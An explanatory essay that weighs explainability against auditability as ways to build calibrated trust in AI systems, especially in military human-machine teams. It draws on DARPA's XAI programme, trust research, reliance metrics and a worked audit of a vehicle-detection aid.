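# Explainability and auditability as sources of trust in AI systems

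## What is being compared, and what counts as better trust

Explainability and auditability both affect how far people will depend on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system is explainable if it, or tools applied to it, can show people how and why it reached a conclusion. It is auditable if people can inspect its data, models, development and operation and check them against a standard. For example, a program that suggests a tumour might explain its conclusion by showing a doctor which part of the scan led to it. The hospital could also audit the program before buying it by having specialists go through its training data and error records. Either the explanation or the audit could increase or decrease the doctor's trust in the program.

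In research on military AI, it is an open question whether understanding how a system arrives at a given conclusion does more to build, maintain and adjust trust than being able to see into its data and models. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists this question as a topic for future work. The paper is about human-machine teams, in which people and AI systems or robots share a task and depend on each other's actions.

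The question arose from a gap CSET had noticed in Pentagon spending. In October 2020 it published an analysis of the fiscal 2020 research budgets of the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 percent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4 percent). A word count is a crude measure, and Konaev and colleagues conceded in a footnote that other descriptions used related words such as reliability, robustness and explainability, though they did not accept these as synonyms for trust.

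They offered two reasons for the gap. First, most of what researchers knew about trust in machines came from older automation that follows fixed rules, and work on systems that learn from data had not caught up. Second, trust is hard to measure, so defence programmes preferred to engineer features that they expected to produce it. These features included explainability and auditability, but the programmes said little about which mattered more to the soldiers operating the systems.

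The question doesn't specify who examines the data, or whether the aim is to build, maintain or adjust trust. An operator (the team member who works directly with the system and decides whether to act on its output) might look at the data herself, or an inspector might look and tell her the result. Konaev and colleagues mostly had inspectors in mind. They introduced auditable data and design procedures as a kind of transparency that may sway audiences other than the operator, and cited a Defense Department principle that the department's own technical experts should understand how its AI was developed. But they also expected documentation to help users set their expectations, and thought a record of what went wrong might restore trust after an accident. The aim matters because what persuades a new user on the first day may not help six months later, when the system starts to fail in bad weather.

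### Explainability and auditability

Policy documents and research papers tend to list explainability and auditability side by side, which doesn't establish which one deserves funding. In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) sorted the technologies that can foster trust into four classes: fairness, explainability, auditability and safety. Explanations serve everyone with a stake in an outcome, including end users, while auditability lets third parties and regulators supervise, challenge or monitor a model. The researchers also rated how much each class matters to the qualities that make a technology seem trustworthy, and they rated explainability above auditability for every quality. However, the ratings reflect their own understanding of the field, and they also argue in the paper that a traceable history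 of data and models gives more transparency than explanations of current outcomes.

Definitions of explainability differ in breadth. For Konaev and colleagues, it includes conveying a system's strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in future. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) limits it to backward-looking information about the reasoning behind an action or recommendation, and classes a live display of what the system is doing as "display transparency". In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it made a decision, and interpretability covers why it made that decision and what the decision means for the user. The broad sense of explainability includes both how and why a system made a decision.

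An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards set in advance. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe auditability as whatever makes such an evaluation possible, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They maintain that a system can be auditable whether or not anyone can explain its outputs. One of their examples is an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which found systematic bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict reoffending. The finding concerns the pattern of scores across many defendants, so it does not depend on explaining how the program produced any individual score.

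Four differences separate the typical explanation from the typical audit.

| | Explanation | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| What people examine | Usually one output | The whole system: data, model, development, records of use |
| When | Around a decision, or in a review of it afterwards | Before release, at intervals, or after an incident |
| Who examines it | The operator, or a person whom the decision affects | The developer's own audit team, an outside firm, a regulator, researchers |
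| Whose checking the trust rests on | The operator's | The auditor's, which the operator learns about second-hand |

Some explanations describe a model's overall behaviour, so the top row shows only a tendency. Timing also limits the use of explanations. The National Academies committee judged that operators generally cannot absorb an extensive explanation when their workload is high, so it has to come in the quieter period before someone acts on a recommendation, or in the debriefing.

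The bottom row matters most for trust. An explanation leaves the operator to judge the system, though she may have only seconds to do it and no training in statistics. An audit gives that job to people with more time and better tools, but the operator then has to believe them. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies seldom share the results. External auditors partly address this concern. Whether an audit is internal or external, it can improve a system without changing the operator's trust if nothing about the audit reaches her.

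### Cases near the line

Real products mix these features, and four of the mixtures come up often enough to need sorting.

A developer may show users a short summary of where the training images came from, how many there were, and which groups of people they depict. Like audit material, the summary describes the whole system and stays the same from one output to the next, but the user does the checking. It clearly falls under CSET's phrase about visibility into data, and is best classed as inspection by the user. She can learn from it that the program was trained on few patients like this one, but not why the program gave this answer. Linking a decision to the particular training examples behind it, which NIST recommends for transparency and accountability, would provide part of an explanation. So would displaying the raw data that the system is currently taking into account, which the National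 Academies committee lists as a way to help human teammates see a system's limits or biases.

Some models are simple enough to read. In a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, a user can follow one case to its conclusion and an auditor can check every branch. Toreini and colleagues call this *ex ante* explanation, in contrast to *ex post* methods, which use a second model to help people understand the behaviour of one they cannot read. Because a readable model serves both explanation and audit, an experiment showing that people trust such models more would not answer CSET's question. A readable model also does not make a system fully auditable, because an auditor cannot tell from the branches of a tree whether people labelled the training cases carelessly.

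A chatbot may also cite a source beside its answer. Like an explanation, the citation belongs to one output and appears at the moment of use, and the user can follow it up. But it need not show how the system reached the answer, since a program can attach a good reference that played no part in producing the text. The citation gives the user evidence against which to test the claim, so it is closer to inspection, on the scale of a single answer.

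The last mixture is an auditor's use of an interpretability tool, which is software for tracing what happens inside a model. The technique is explanatory, but this use of it is an audit, because the auditor applies it to many outputs, measures the result against a standard and acts on behalf of others, and the operator may never see any of it. Verma and colleagues list the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing, and NIST likewise holds that explainable systems lend themselves to audit. Explainability and auditability therefore support each other at the developer's end, but they compete when someone has to decide what to show an operator with limited attention, or where to spend a limited budget.

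### Trust that fits the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which drew together research from engineering, psychology and the study of organisations, gives a commonly used definition of trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions are necessary. A clerk who checks every figure has no need to trust the calculator, and nobody needs to trust a program whose mistakes do no harm. Other researchers quoted in the paper describe trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. In plain terms, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would do harm.

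Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system merits dependence for a given task, whatever anyone believes about it. People can trust a system less or more than it merits. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, high reliability does not guarantee trust, and a convincing demonstration can produce too much of it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the given task and conditions. Lee and See give examples of both excessive and insufficient trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Konaev and colleagues add a military case of excessive trust, the 2003 friendly-fire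 incident in which a US Patriot missile battery destroyed a Navy jet.

Trust should match a system's capability in each situation, not only on average. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for how closely it follows a particular function or moment. Suppose a detection system is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in fog. An operator who has the same middling trust in it in both conditions trusts it too little on clear days and too much on foggy ones, even though her average trust may closely match its average accuracy.

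Lee and See also sorted the information on which people can base their trust into three kinds: performance (what the system does, including its record so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it and for what use). An explanation gives information about process. Documentation, the written record of a system's data, design, tests and intended uses, covers purpose and often performance, and a thorough audit can cover all three. A record of accuracy alone covers only performance, but perhaps people mainly need to know how often the system is right. That would make such a record a third possible source of trust, besides explanation and audit. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Toreini and colleagues likewise assume that a system must be accurate to be trustworthy. Konaev and colleagues themselves cite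 robot experiments in which reliability seemed to matter more than explanations.

These sources of trust can conflict. Lee and See distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, whose capabilities people can judge well. The best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand, and they thought a simpler, less capable system might occasionally be better because people would know when to rely on it. Their first advice to designers was to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

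### Measuring trust and reliance

Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People's confidence in their own ability matters too. In one study Lee and See cite, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

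Researchers get different answers depending on what they measure. Surveys measure attitudes by asking people how much they trust a system, while behavioural tests record whether people take its advice. Some researchers also try to infer trust from physiological signals, such as brain activity and facial expression, according to Konaev and colleagues. A person can report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with her. She can also distrust a system but use it because her job requires it.

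Behaviour is the better guide to whether trust is appropriate, but only some ways of measuring it are informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. Eight studies counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis argue that none of these measures shows on its own whether a person could tell good advice from bad. For example, a user who often agrees with an accurate system may be judging its advice carefully or accepting all of it without checking.

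Twenty of the 22 studies dealt with part of the problem by having people decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. Experimenters can then exclude the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start. This design gives two measures, and a good decision-maker scores high on both. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

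Most of this evidence comes from conditions unlike those in cockpits and hospital wards. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, often crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

### Why more trust is not better trust

An invented example shows how the measures can differ. An aid gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. The user makes an error only by rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. At first the user accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. After the developer changes the display, perhaps by adding an explanation or an auditor's badge, the user accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The last column adds a user who accepts everything.

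| | Before the change | After the change | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 78 | 76 | 80 |

A decision is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. She made 78 correct decisions before the change (64 plus 14) and 76 after it (72 plus 4), although she accepted 18 more answers. A developer who counted only acceptance would report a success, and survey results might well support that conclusion. Overreliance also rose, from 30 percent of the wrong answers to 80 percent. The user was 50 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one before the change, but only 10 points more likely afterwards, so she lost most of her ability to tell them apart.

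Comparing the user's overall acceptance rate with the aid's accuracy would hide this. The aid is right 80 percent of the time, so when her acceptance rate rises from 70 to 88 percent, it moves closer to the aid's accuracy and she looks better calibrated on average. But she is trusting the aid in the wrong cases, the failure described by Lee and See's concept of resolution.

Final accuracy is misleading too, as the last column shows. The user who accepts everything gets 80 cases right, more than the careful user gets with either display, although she exercises no judgement. Whether that makes her the better user depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does twice the harm of rejecting a right one, the original display leads to 28 units of harm (16 wrong rejections, plus 6 wrong acceptances counted double), while the new display and blind acceptance lead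 to 40 each. If rejecting a right answer does twice the harm of accepting a wrong one, the new display leads to 32 units and the original to 38, so the change was an improvement. The two kinds of mistake should therefore be weighted differently for a missile battery than for a film recommender.

Researchers have known for two decades that increasing trust can be harmful, but the habit of treating a rise in trust as good news persists. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a recent systematic review, found that the literature does not yet prioritize appropriate trust over greater trust. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* warns that explanations in particular can raise trust without making it more appropriate. A fair comparison of explanation, audit and tested performance therefore needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, and a rough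 estimate of the harm from rejecting right advice and from accepting wrong advice.

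## The case for explanation

The case for putting explanation first starts with an operator who must immediately accept or reject a single output. Test results and audits describe how the system performs across many cases, but she can trust them and still not know whether this case is an exception. Defenders of explanation therefore argue that she needs a reason for this particular output.

Good results can also hide a fault. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley imagines a system that selects buildings for air strikes. It confuses two buildings and designates the wrong one, which also happens to contain enemy fighters. The strike would be recorded as a success, and the operators might never learn that the system had failed. Seeing why it chose that building would have given them a chance to notice.

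The argument has four steps:

1. Users need to predict when a system will fail.
2. Knowing the reasons behind its outputs helps them to predict this.
3. Designers can present those reasons in a form that users can use.
4. Explanation therefore brings users' trust into line with what the system can do.

"Reasons" here means the factors that produced an output. The word does not imply that the system deliberates.

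### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

In May 2017, DARPA began a four-year research programme based on this argument. The programme used the same broad definition of explainable AI as Konaev and colleagues. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), a progress report from the first year, lists questions that users need to answer, including when the system succeeds, when it fails and how to correct an error.

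*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two kinds of user the programme was meant to serve. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of data and often raises false alarms, and she must decide which to report or pursue. An operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions, reviews their behaviour afterwards, and decides which tasks to delegate next time. The analyst judges a single output before acting on it, while the operator improves her mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, for use in later decisions.

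Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insisted that nobody could measure the quality of an explanation from the software alone, so the teams had to test its effect on people. They had to measure whether users were satisfied with the explanation, whether their mental model of the system was accurate, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. The planned experiments compared full explanations with partial ones, with none, and with a conventional system that could not produce explanations.

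Turek's DARPA slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants, most of whom worked unsupervised. People preferred systems that gave explanations. The explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, as the argument predicts. But they improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports an example of the first limit. After a brief learning period, participants classified pictures of breast cancer cells almost as well as the network did, so explanations brought no improvement. Turek's findings are one-line takeaways without effect sizes, so they show what the programme's researchers concluded but not how much explanations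 helped.

### How explanations are made

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. The method adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much the output changes when each one is added, and averages those changes for each input.

Suppose a detection aid searches for vehicles hidden under trees, using a heat signature (cue A) and fresh tracks (cue B). Its score is 0.20 with neither cue, 0.50 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.80 with both. It has raised an alert with both cues present.

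| Order of adding the cues | Rise from A | Rise from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two averages add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80. The operator learns that the heat signature counted for twice as much as the tracks. If she can see that the heat comes from a rock that has been in the sun all day, she has a good reason to reject the alert. The aid does not take this into account, and the attribution shows her where it matters.

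The attribution also leaves a good deal out. Alone, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.20 arises only when both cues are present, and the Shapley method splits it evenly between them. A different aid that scored 0.60 with A alone and 0.40 with B alone would produce the same attributions. With an alert threshold of 0.55, however, A alone would set off the second aid but not the first. The operator also cannot tell from the attribution how often alerts with a score of 0.80 are right, or whether the aid regularly mistakes rocks for vehicles. Finally, the shares depend on the starting point. This example starts from no cues, whereas *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) starts from the average prediction.

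A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the answer. Without the tracks, the first aid would not have raised an alert, but the second still would have. The counterfactual shows this difference, which the attributions do not show.

A team in DARPA's programme found it difficult to choose which counterfactual to give. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected her in brighter clothes, but its inputs are pixels, and nobody can reliably translate a change in pixels into a statement about clothing. The team therefore trained a separate causal model on concepts that users understand. Even then, many different changes would have altered a given decision, and software cannot reliably pick the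 relevant one. The team illustrated this with an example from philosophy: if some flowers die, it is true that they would have lived had the Queen of England watered them, but people want an explanation that involves the gardener.

A system can also show similar past cases. Turek describes a tool for chest images that justifies its verdict on a collapsed lung with examples of what it has learned, chosen to teach the user the reasons for it as efficiently as possible. A radiologist can compare these examples with the new image, as she already compares patients.

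Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary sentences, either step by step before the answer or as a justification afterwards. These explanations are the easiest kind to read and produce, but they are also the least certain to reflect the underlying computation, because the model generates them the same way it generates any other text.

### From reasons to calibrated trust

Even when a system is right more often than its operator, she needs to predict its individual failures rather than accept everything it tells her. A good average can hide conditions in which a system does badly, as with the detection system in fog. Motley adds that testers cannot try every combination of conditions, so some failures will be new to everyone.

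A more modest proposal is to show the operator how confident the system is in each output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews an experiment in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with confidence scores alone. Defenders of explanation can reply that a confidence score is useful only if it drops when the system faces a case it can't handle reliably, and the National Academies committee worried about systems that cannot recognise their own limits. This objection is fair, but an explanation generated from the same model may also fail to reveal those limits.

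Druce and colleagues' main experiment is the best support for the claim that reasons help people predict failure. Participants defended a base with two groups of marines in a small scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II, and could hand one group over to an AI. The researchers had planted faults in the AI so that it performed badly in about a third of the rounds. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants showed no significant improvement before the explanations, but after working through them, they were better at choosing when to use the AI. Some even positioned their own units to lure enemies out of the area where it failed. However, each planted fault followed a rule that fits in one sentence, which may not be true of natural faults.

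Language models' written explanations also help predict their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to judge cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. Seeing the explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and perfect accuracy. For example, an increase from 70 to 76 percent accuracy would close 20 percent of the gap. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

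Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped both people and models acting as judges predict its behavior. The explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many of the answers without them. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a justification written after the answer.

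But to predict when a system will be wrong, a person needs to know both what it will answer and what the right answer is likely to be. The radiologists in Turek's example were better at predicting the program's verdict than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Explanation helps only with predicting the system's answer, so it should be most useful where the operator has her own knowledge of the subject, as with the sun-warmed rock. The StarCraft players had such knowledge, because they could see the AI failing.

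For some systems, there is also no meaningful reasoning to explain. Before their work on StarCraft, Druce and colleagues tried to explain an AI that had learned to play Amidar, a maze game from the 1980s. It seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but their software could not produce a sensible account of its moves. When they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited, the AI's score plummeted every time. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. The researchers compared it to an actor who storms out of the room because the script says so. This offers some support for explanation, since the search for reasons exposed the weakness. Training systems in more varied conditions and choosing learning methods that generalise better can also help. In one test with 10,000 training variants, the best method coped with 90 percent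 of new environments, compared with 80 percent for the original.

Users may not be able to make use of the reasons a system gives. Early medical AI could print its chain of rules, but the National Academies committee notes that these accounts tended to contain more than people wanted to know, or to rely on reasoning they did not understand. Druce and colleagues' first StarCraft scenario failed for a similar reason, because nobody without a background in AI could learn all of the AI's tactics in the hour available. Their later participants had to read explanations aloud and reflect on them, but some still rejected a correct explanation because no human player would fail in that way.

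The usual reply is to tailor explanations to the user and save them for quieter times. This is sensible, but it gives up the part of the original claim that says explanations help with the decision at hand. An explanation that the operator studies on Monday improves her general picture of the system, as a good test report might, but it does not explain the output she has to judge on Thursday. That part of the claim holds best for people like DARPA's analyst, who has time to read.

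Even a usable explanation may raise trust for the wrong reasons. Building on Lee and See, the National Academies committee says people may trust a system because it makes them feel safe, because it talks like a competent member of their profession, or because they have followed its reasoning. Only following the reasoning gives them grounds for accepting one output and rejecting another, and it takes the most time. The committee cites studies in which explanations increased trust without providing any meaningful new information. Explanations can also lower trust. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), participants rated an AI teammate as more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less. Defenders answer that this is why DARPA measured appropriate trust as well as satisfaction. The step from explanation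 to calibrated trust therefore has to be tested by experiment, and it does not follow from the other three steps.

### Models simple enough to read

Many of these difficulties arise because someone has to explain a model that nobody can read. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should avoid the problem by using readable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She counts a model as a black box if its formula is too complicated to understand or its owner keeps it secret.

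Rudin's argument is partly about honesty. A second model that explains a black box can be misleading about it, whereas a readable model comes with its own explanation, which she said in a 2020 talk is faithful to what the model computes. She also argues from the consequences of secrecy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that during the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. In her 2021 slides, Rudin presents this as a case in which the public will never know where the model went wrong.

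Rudin proposes that no one should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges that this rule would probably exclude black boxes from almost all such decisions.

The standard objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees the reverse. But their chart of this trade-off is only "notional", and Rudin calls the idea that the trade-off is necessary a myth. She says that readable models do not seem to lose accuracy in high-stakes decisions, and that developers who understand a model can find its mistakes and improve it. One DARPA project offers some support for her claim about improving models. Turek reports that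 a technique adapted from explanation tools raised accuracy at identifying bird species from 82.3 to 85.0 percent, although the underlying model was still a neural network.

Rudin's case is most convincing for decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts, such as parole. It is much weaker for open-ended work with language, where no readable model performs nearly as well as today's large ones. Size can also make a normally readable kind of model hard to follow. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that hardly anyone could follow a decision tree with thousands of branching points, even printed as a large poster.

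A readable model might be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose a black box makes 5 errors in 100 cases and a readable model makes 8. If the operator never overrules a right answer, the readable model leads to fewer final errors as long as she catches at least four more of its mistakes than of the black box's. Druce and colleagues concluded from their experiments, much as Lee and See had, that a simpler system can sometimes serve people better than a more capable one.

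### Reasons owed to people

Another argument for explanation is that people who answer for a decision should be able to give grounds for it, whether or not explanations improve decisions. "The system recommended it" is a poor defence for a commander or a judge. Verhagen discusses this as part of meaningful human control, which requires that people stay in control of an AI system's behaviour and bear moral responsibility for it. One condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands both its behaviour and its moral effects; otherwise, the operator is there mainly to take the blame.

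The kind of explanation people receive can affect how readily they overrule an AI system. Verhagen had 72 people work with a simulated firefighting agent that made some decisions itself and passed the more morally sensitive ones to them. Some participants saw only the agent's rating of how sensitive each decision was. Others also saw either a Shapley breakdown of how the agent had calculated the rating or the likely consequences of each option for the victims. People who saw the consequences overruled the agent's division of labour more often and took more decisions back for themselves. Those who saw the breakdown behaved much like those who saw only the rating.

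The person affected by a decision also has a claim to reasons, because he cannot contest it without knowing its basis. Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. She warns that a typing error in such a score can add years to a prison term. An explanation that listed the factors behind his score might have helped Rodriguez spot the mistake. But to prove it, he would have needed someone to check the recorded inputs against his file and recalculate the score.

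## The case for inspection and audit

A prisoner who suspects a mistake in his risk score needs help from someone who can see the records and knows how to check them. Defenders of auditability hold that almost everyone needs the same kind of help with almost every AI system. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that most people cannot assess individual AI systems and do not need to. They can trust a system of rules, inspectors and penalties, provided they can see that it works. This regulatory system would be based on documentation that outside auditors can examine.

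### Trust in a system of rules

Bran Knowles, a data science lecturer at Lancaster University, and John Richards, a researcher at IBM, point out that members of the public are mostly subject to AI rather than using it themselves. A man who applies for a loan may never learn that an AI system scored him. He did not choose the system and cannot follow its record, so his distrust puts little commercial pressure on the system's owner.

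Knowles and Richards contrast his situation with Toreini and colleagues' model of trust, in which a person forms a belief about a system's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Members of the public lack the expertise to form a sound belief and often do not know what the risks are. Even if they did, they could rarely opt out.

People already trust many things they cannot check. To explain how, Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who analysed institutions in terms of shared symbols, norms and power. Patients recognise a doctor by her white coat. They learn that medicine has real norms when a doctor who breaks them loses her licence, which requires somebody with the power to take it away. Even a well-worded rule soon loses its authority if nobody enforces it.

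In AI, the "institution" is the whole arrangement that sets and enforces rules for developers, not the companies themselves. The public judges it by the conduct of the people who represent it, such as company staff, legislators and regulators. Knowles and Richards use the sociological term "facework" for conduct that affects this judgement, and give examples of facework that builds or erodes trust.

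| What people look for | Conduct that builds trust | Conduct that erodes trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power: can anyone control these systems? | Pointing to documentation and outside audits of it | Grand promises about future AI; explaining a system's inner workings to the public |
| Norms: do rule-breakers face consequences? | Announcing that a harmful system has gone; displaying a certificate and stressing how rigorous the process was | Hiding failures; companies each certifying themselves |
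| Shared language: what does "trustworthy" mean? | Defining it in terms of the public's own worries | Giving purely technical reasons |

Richards compares AI with other industries in Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*. He says people do not routinely worry about food, aviation or medicines because they trust that a system regulates these industries and punishes breaches of safety rules.

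The comparison makes the argument plausible, but Knowles and Richards did not measure anyone's trust. The comparison shows that people can trust through institutions, but not that audits would do more than explanations for trust in AI. People can also misplace their trust in an institution, since a regulator may look strict but inspect badly. Knowles and Richards reply that having to earn the public's trust forces organisations to become more trustworthy, but that holds only if outsiders can tell a rigorous audit from a lax one.

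### The argument against public explanations

Knowles and Richards go further and claim that explainable AI has no direct role in promoting public trust. They expect public explanations of a system's inner workings to reduce trust, because offering them implies that ordinary people have to judge the system for themselves.

They also argue that explanations leave out what matters for accountability. Someone who knows how a system works still does not know why anyone wanted it, who decided it was good enough, or on what evidence, all of which good documentation records.

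They still see a use for explanation. In their view, an AI system should have no part in a decision if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches its conclusions, and auditors may need explanation tools to find out. They also want the public to be able to challenge AI systems, and hope that lawsuits will set precedents. This is hard to reconcile with their dismissal of public explanations, because a person who doesn't know why a system turned them down has little basis for a lawsuit. They also don't test their prediction that explanations would erode trust.

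The argument applies less directly to an operator, who knows which system she is using and sees its results every day. Knowles and Richards accept that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI need to understand the processes behind its outputs. But an operator is no better able than the loan applicant to examine a million training images, and her organisation can do it for her. Konaev and colleagues note that in the armed forces, risk assessments and safety protocols determine whether a faulty system can return to use. They expect these institutional practices to matter more as systems become harder to understand, because nobody yet knows whether complexity will make operators trust too much or too little.

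### What auditors read

Two common kinds of documentation are datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, and model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A datasheet records why a dataset was created, what it contains, how the examples were collected and labelled, which uses it suits and who maintains it. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and its performance, ideally with separate results for different groups of people or conditions of use. IBM's FactSheets, which Richards helped to develop, likewise record key facts about a system's development and testing.

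Knowles and Richards think such documents already help developers catch problems, but they see two obstacles to using them for external audits. Developers outside heavily regulated sectors such as finance mostly write them for their own purposes and decide what to include. Auditors also lack agreed ways of translating a legal idea such as fairness into statistics. Knowles and Richards therefore propose standard evidence for each requirement and something like case law, a collection of past decisions on which systems were trustworthy and why. The AI community could begin with hypothetical cases.

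Knowles and Richards do not expect the public to read AI documentation. They doubt that members of the public could interpret it well enough to make informed decisions, although people sometimes compare it to nutrition labels. Knowles warns that it could end up like website terms and conditions, which people accept without reading.

### An audit of the detection aid

Suppose an army has bought the detection aid from the earlier example, which looks for vehicles hidden under trees, and asks an independent auditor to check it.

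The auditor and the army begin by setting the standard, before anyone has seen the results. They agree that the aid may miss at most 6 percent of the objects present, and that this limit applies separately to each lighting condition in which crews use the aid. If they waited for the results, they could choose a limit that the aid happened to meet.

Next the auditor obtains the datasheet, the model card and the audit log, which records inputs, outputs, software versions and users' actions as the system runs. When the aid misses a vehicle, the log shows an ordinary scene with no alert. The auditor therefore also needs an independent record of what was there, perhaps from a ground survey or from testers who hid the vehicles themselves.

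The auditor must then choose how much of the system to examine. With access to outputs alone, she can run new images through the aid and count its mistakes. With the training data, she can look for gaps that might explain them, and with the model's internals, she can trace which parts of an image affect the score. Developers often resist deeper access to protect trade secrets. One Air Force respondent told congressional auditors that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the auditors' report.

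Next, the auditor tests the aid by matching the log against 1,000 objects that were really there. She finds that the aid missed 56 of them, or 5.6 percent. That is within the limit, but the standard requires her to split the results by lighting conditions.

| Light | Objects present | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.4% |
| Dusk | 200 | 24 | 12.0% | 7.5% to 16.5% |
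| Both | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% | 4.2% to 7.0% |

The interval allows for chance in a limited sample. For a miss rate *p* among *n* objects, it is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for dusk gives 12 ± 4.5 percent. Even the lower end, 7.5 percent, exceeds the 6 percent limit, so the aid fails at dusk. With only 50 dusk objects and 6 misses, the rate would still be 12 percent, but the interval would run from about 3 to 21 percent, and the auditor could not rule out that the aid met the standard. The formula assumes that the misses are independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger if most of them came from one rainy evening.

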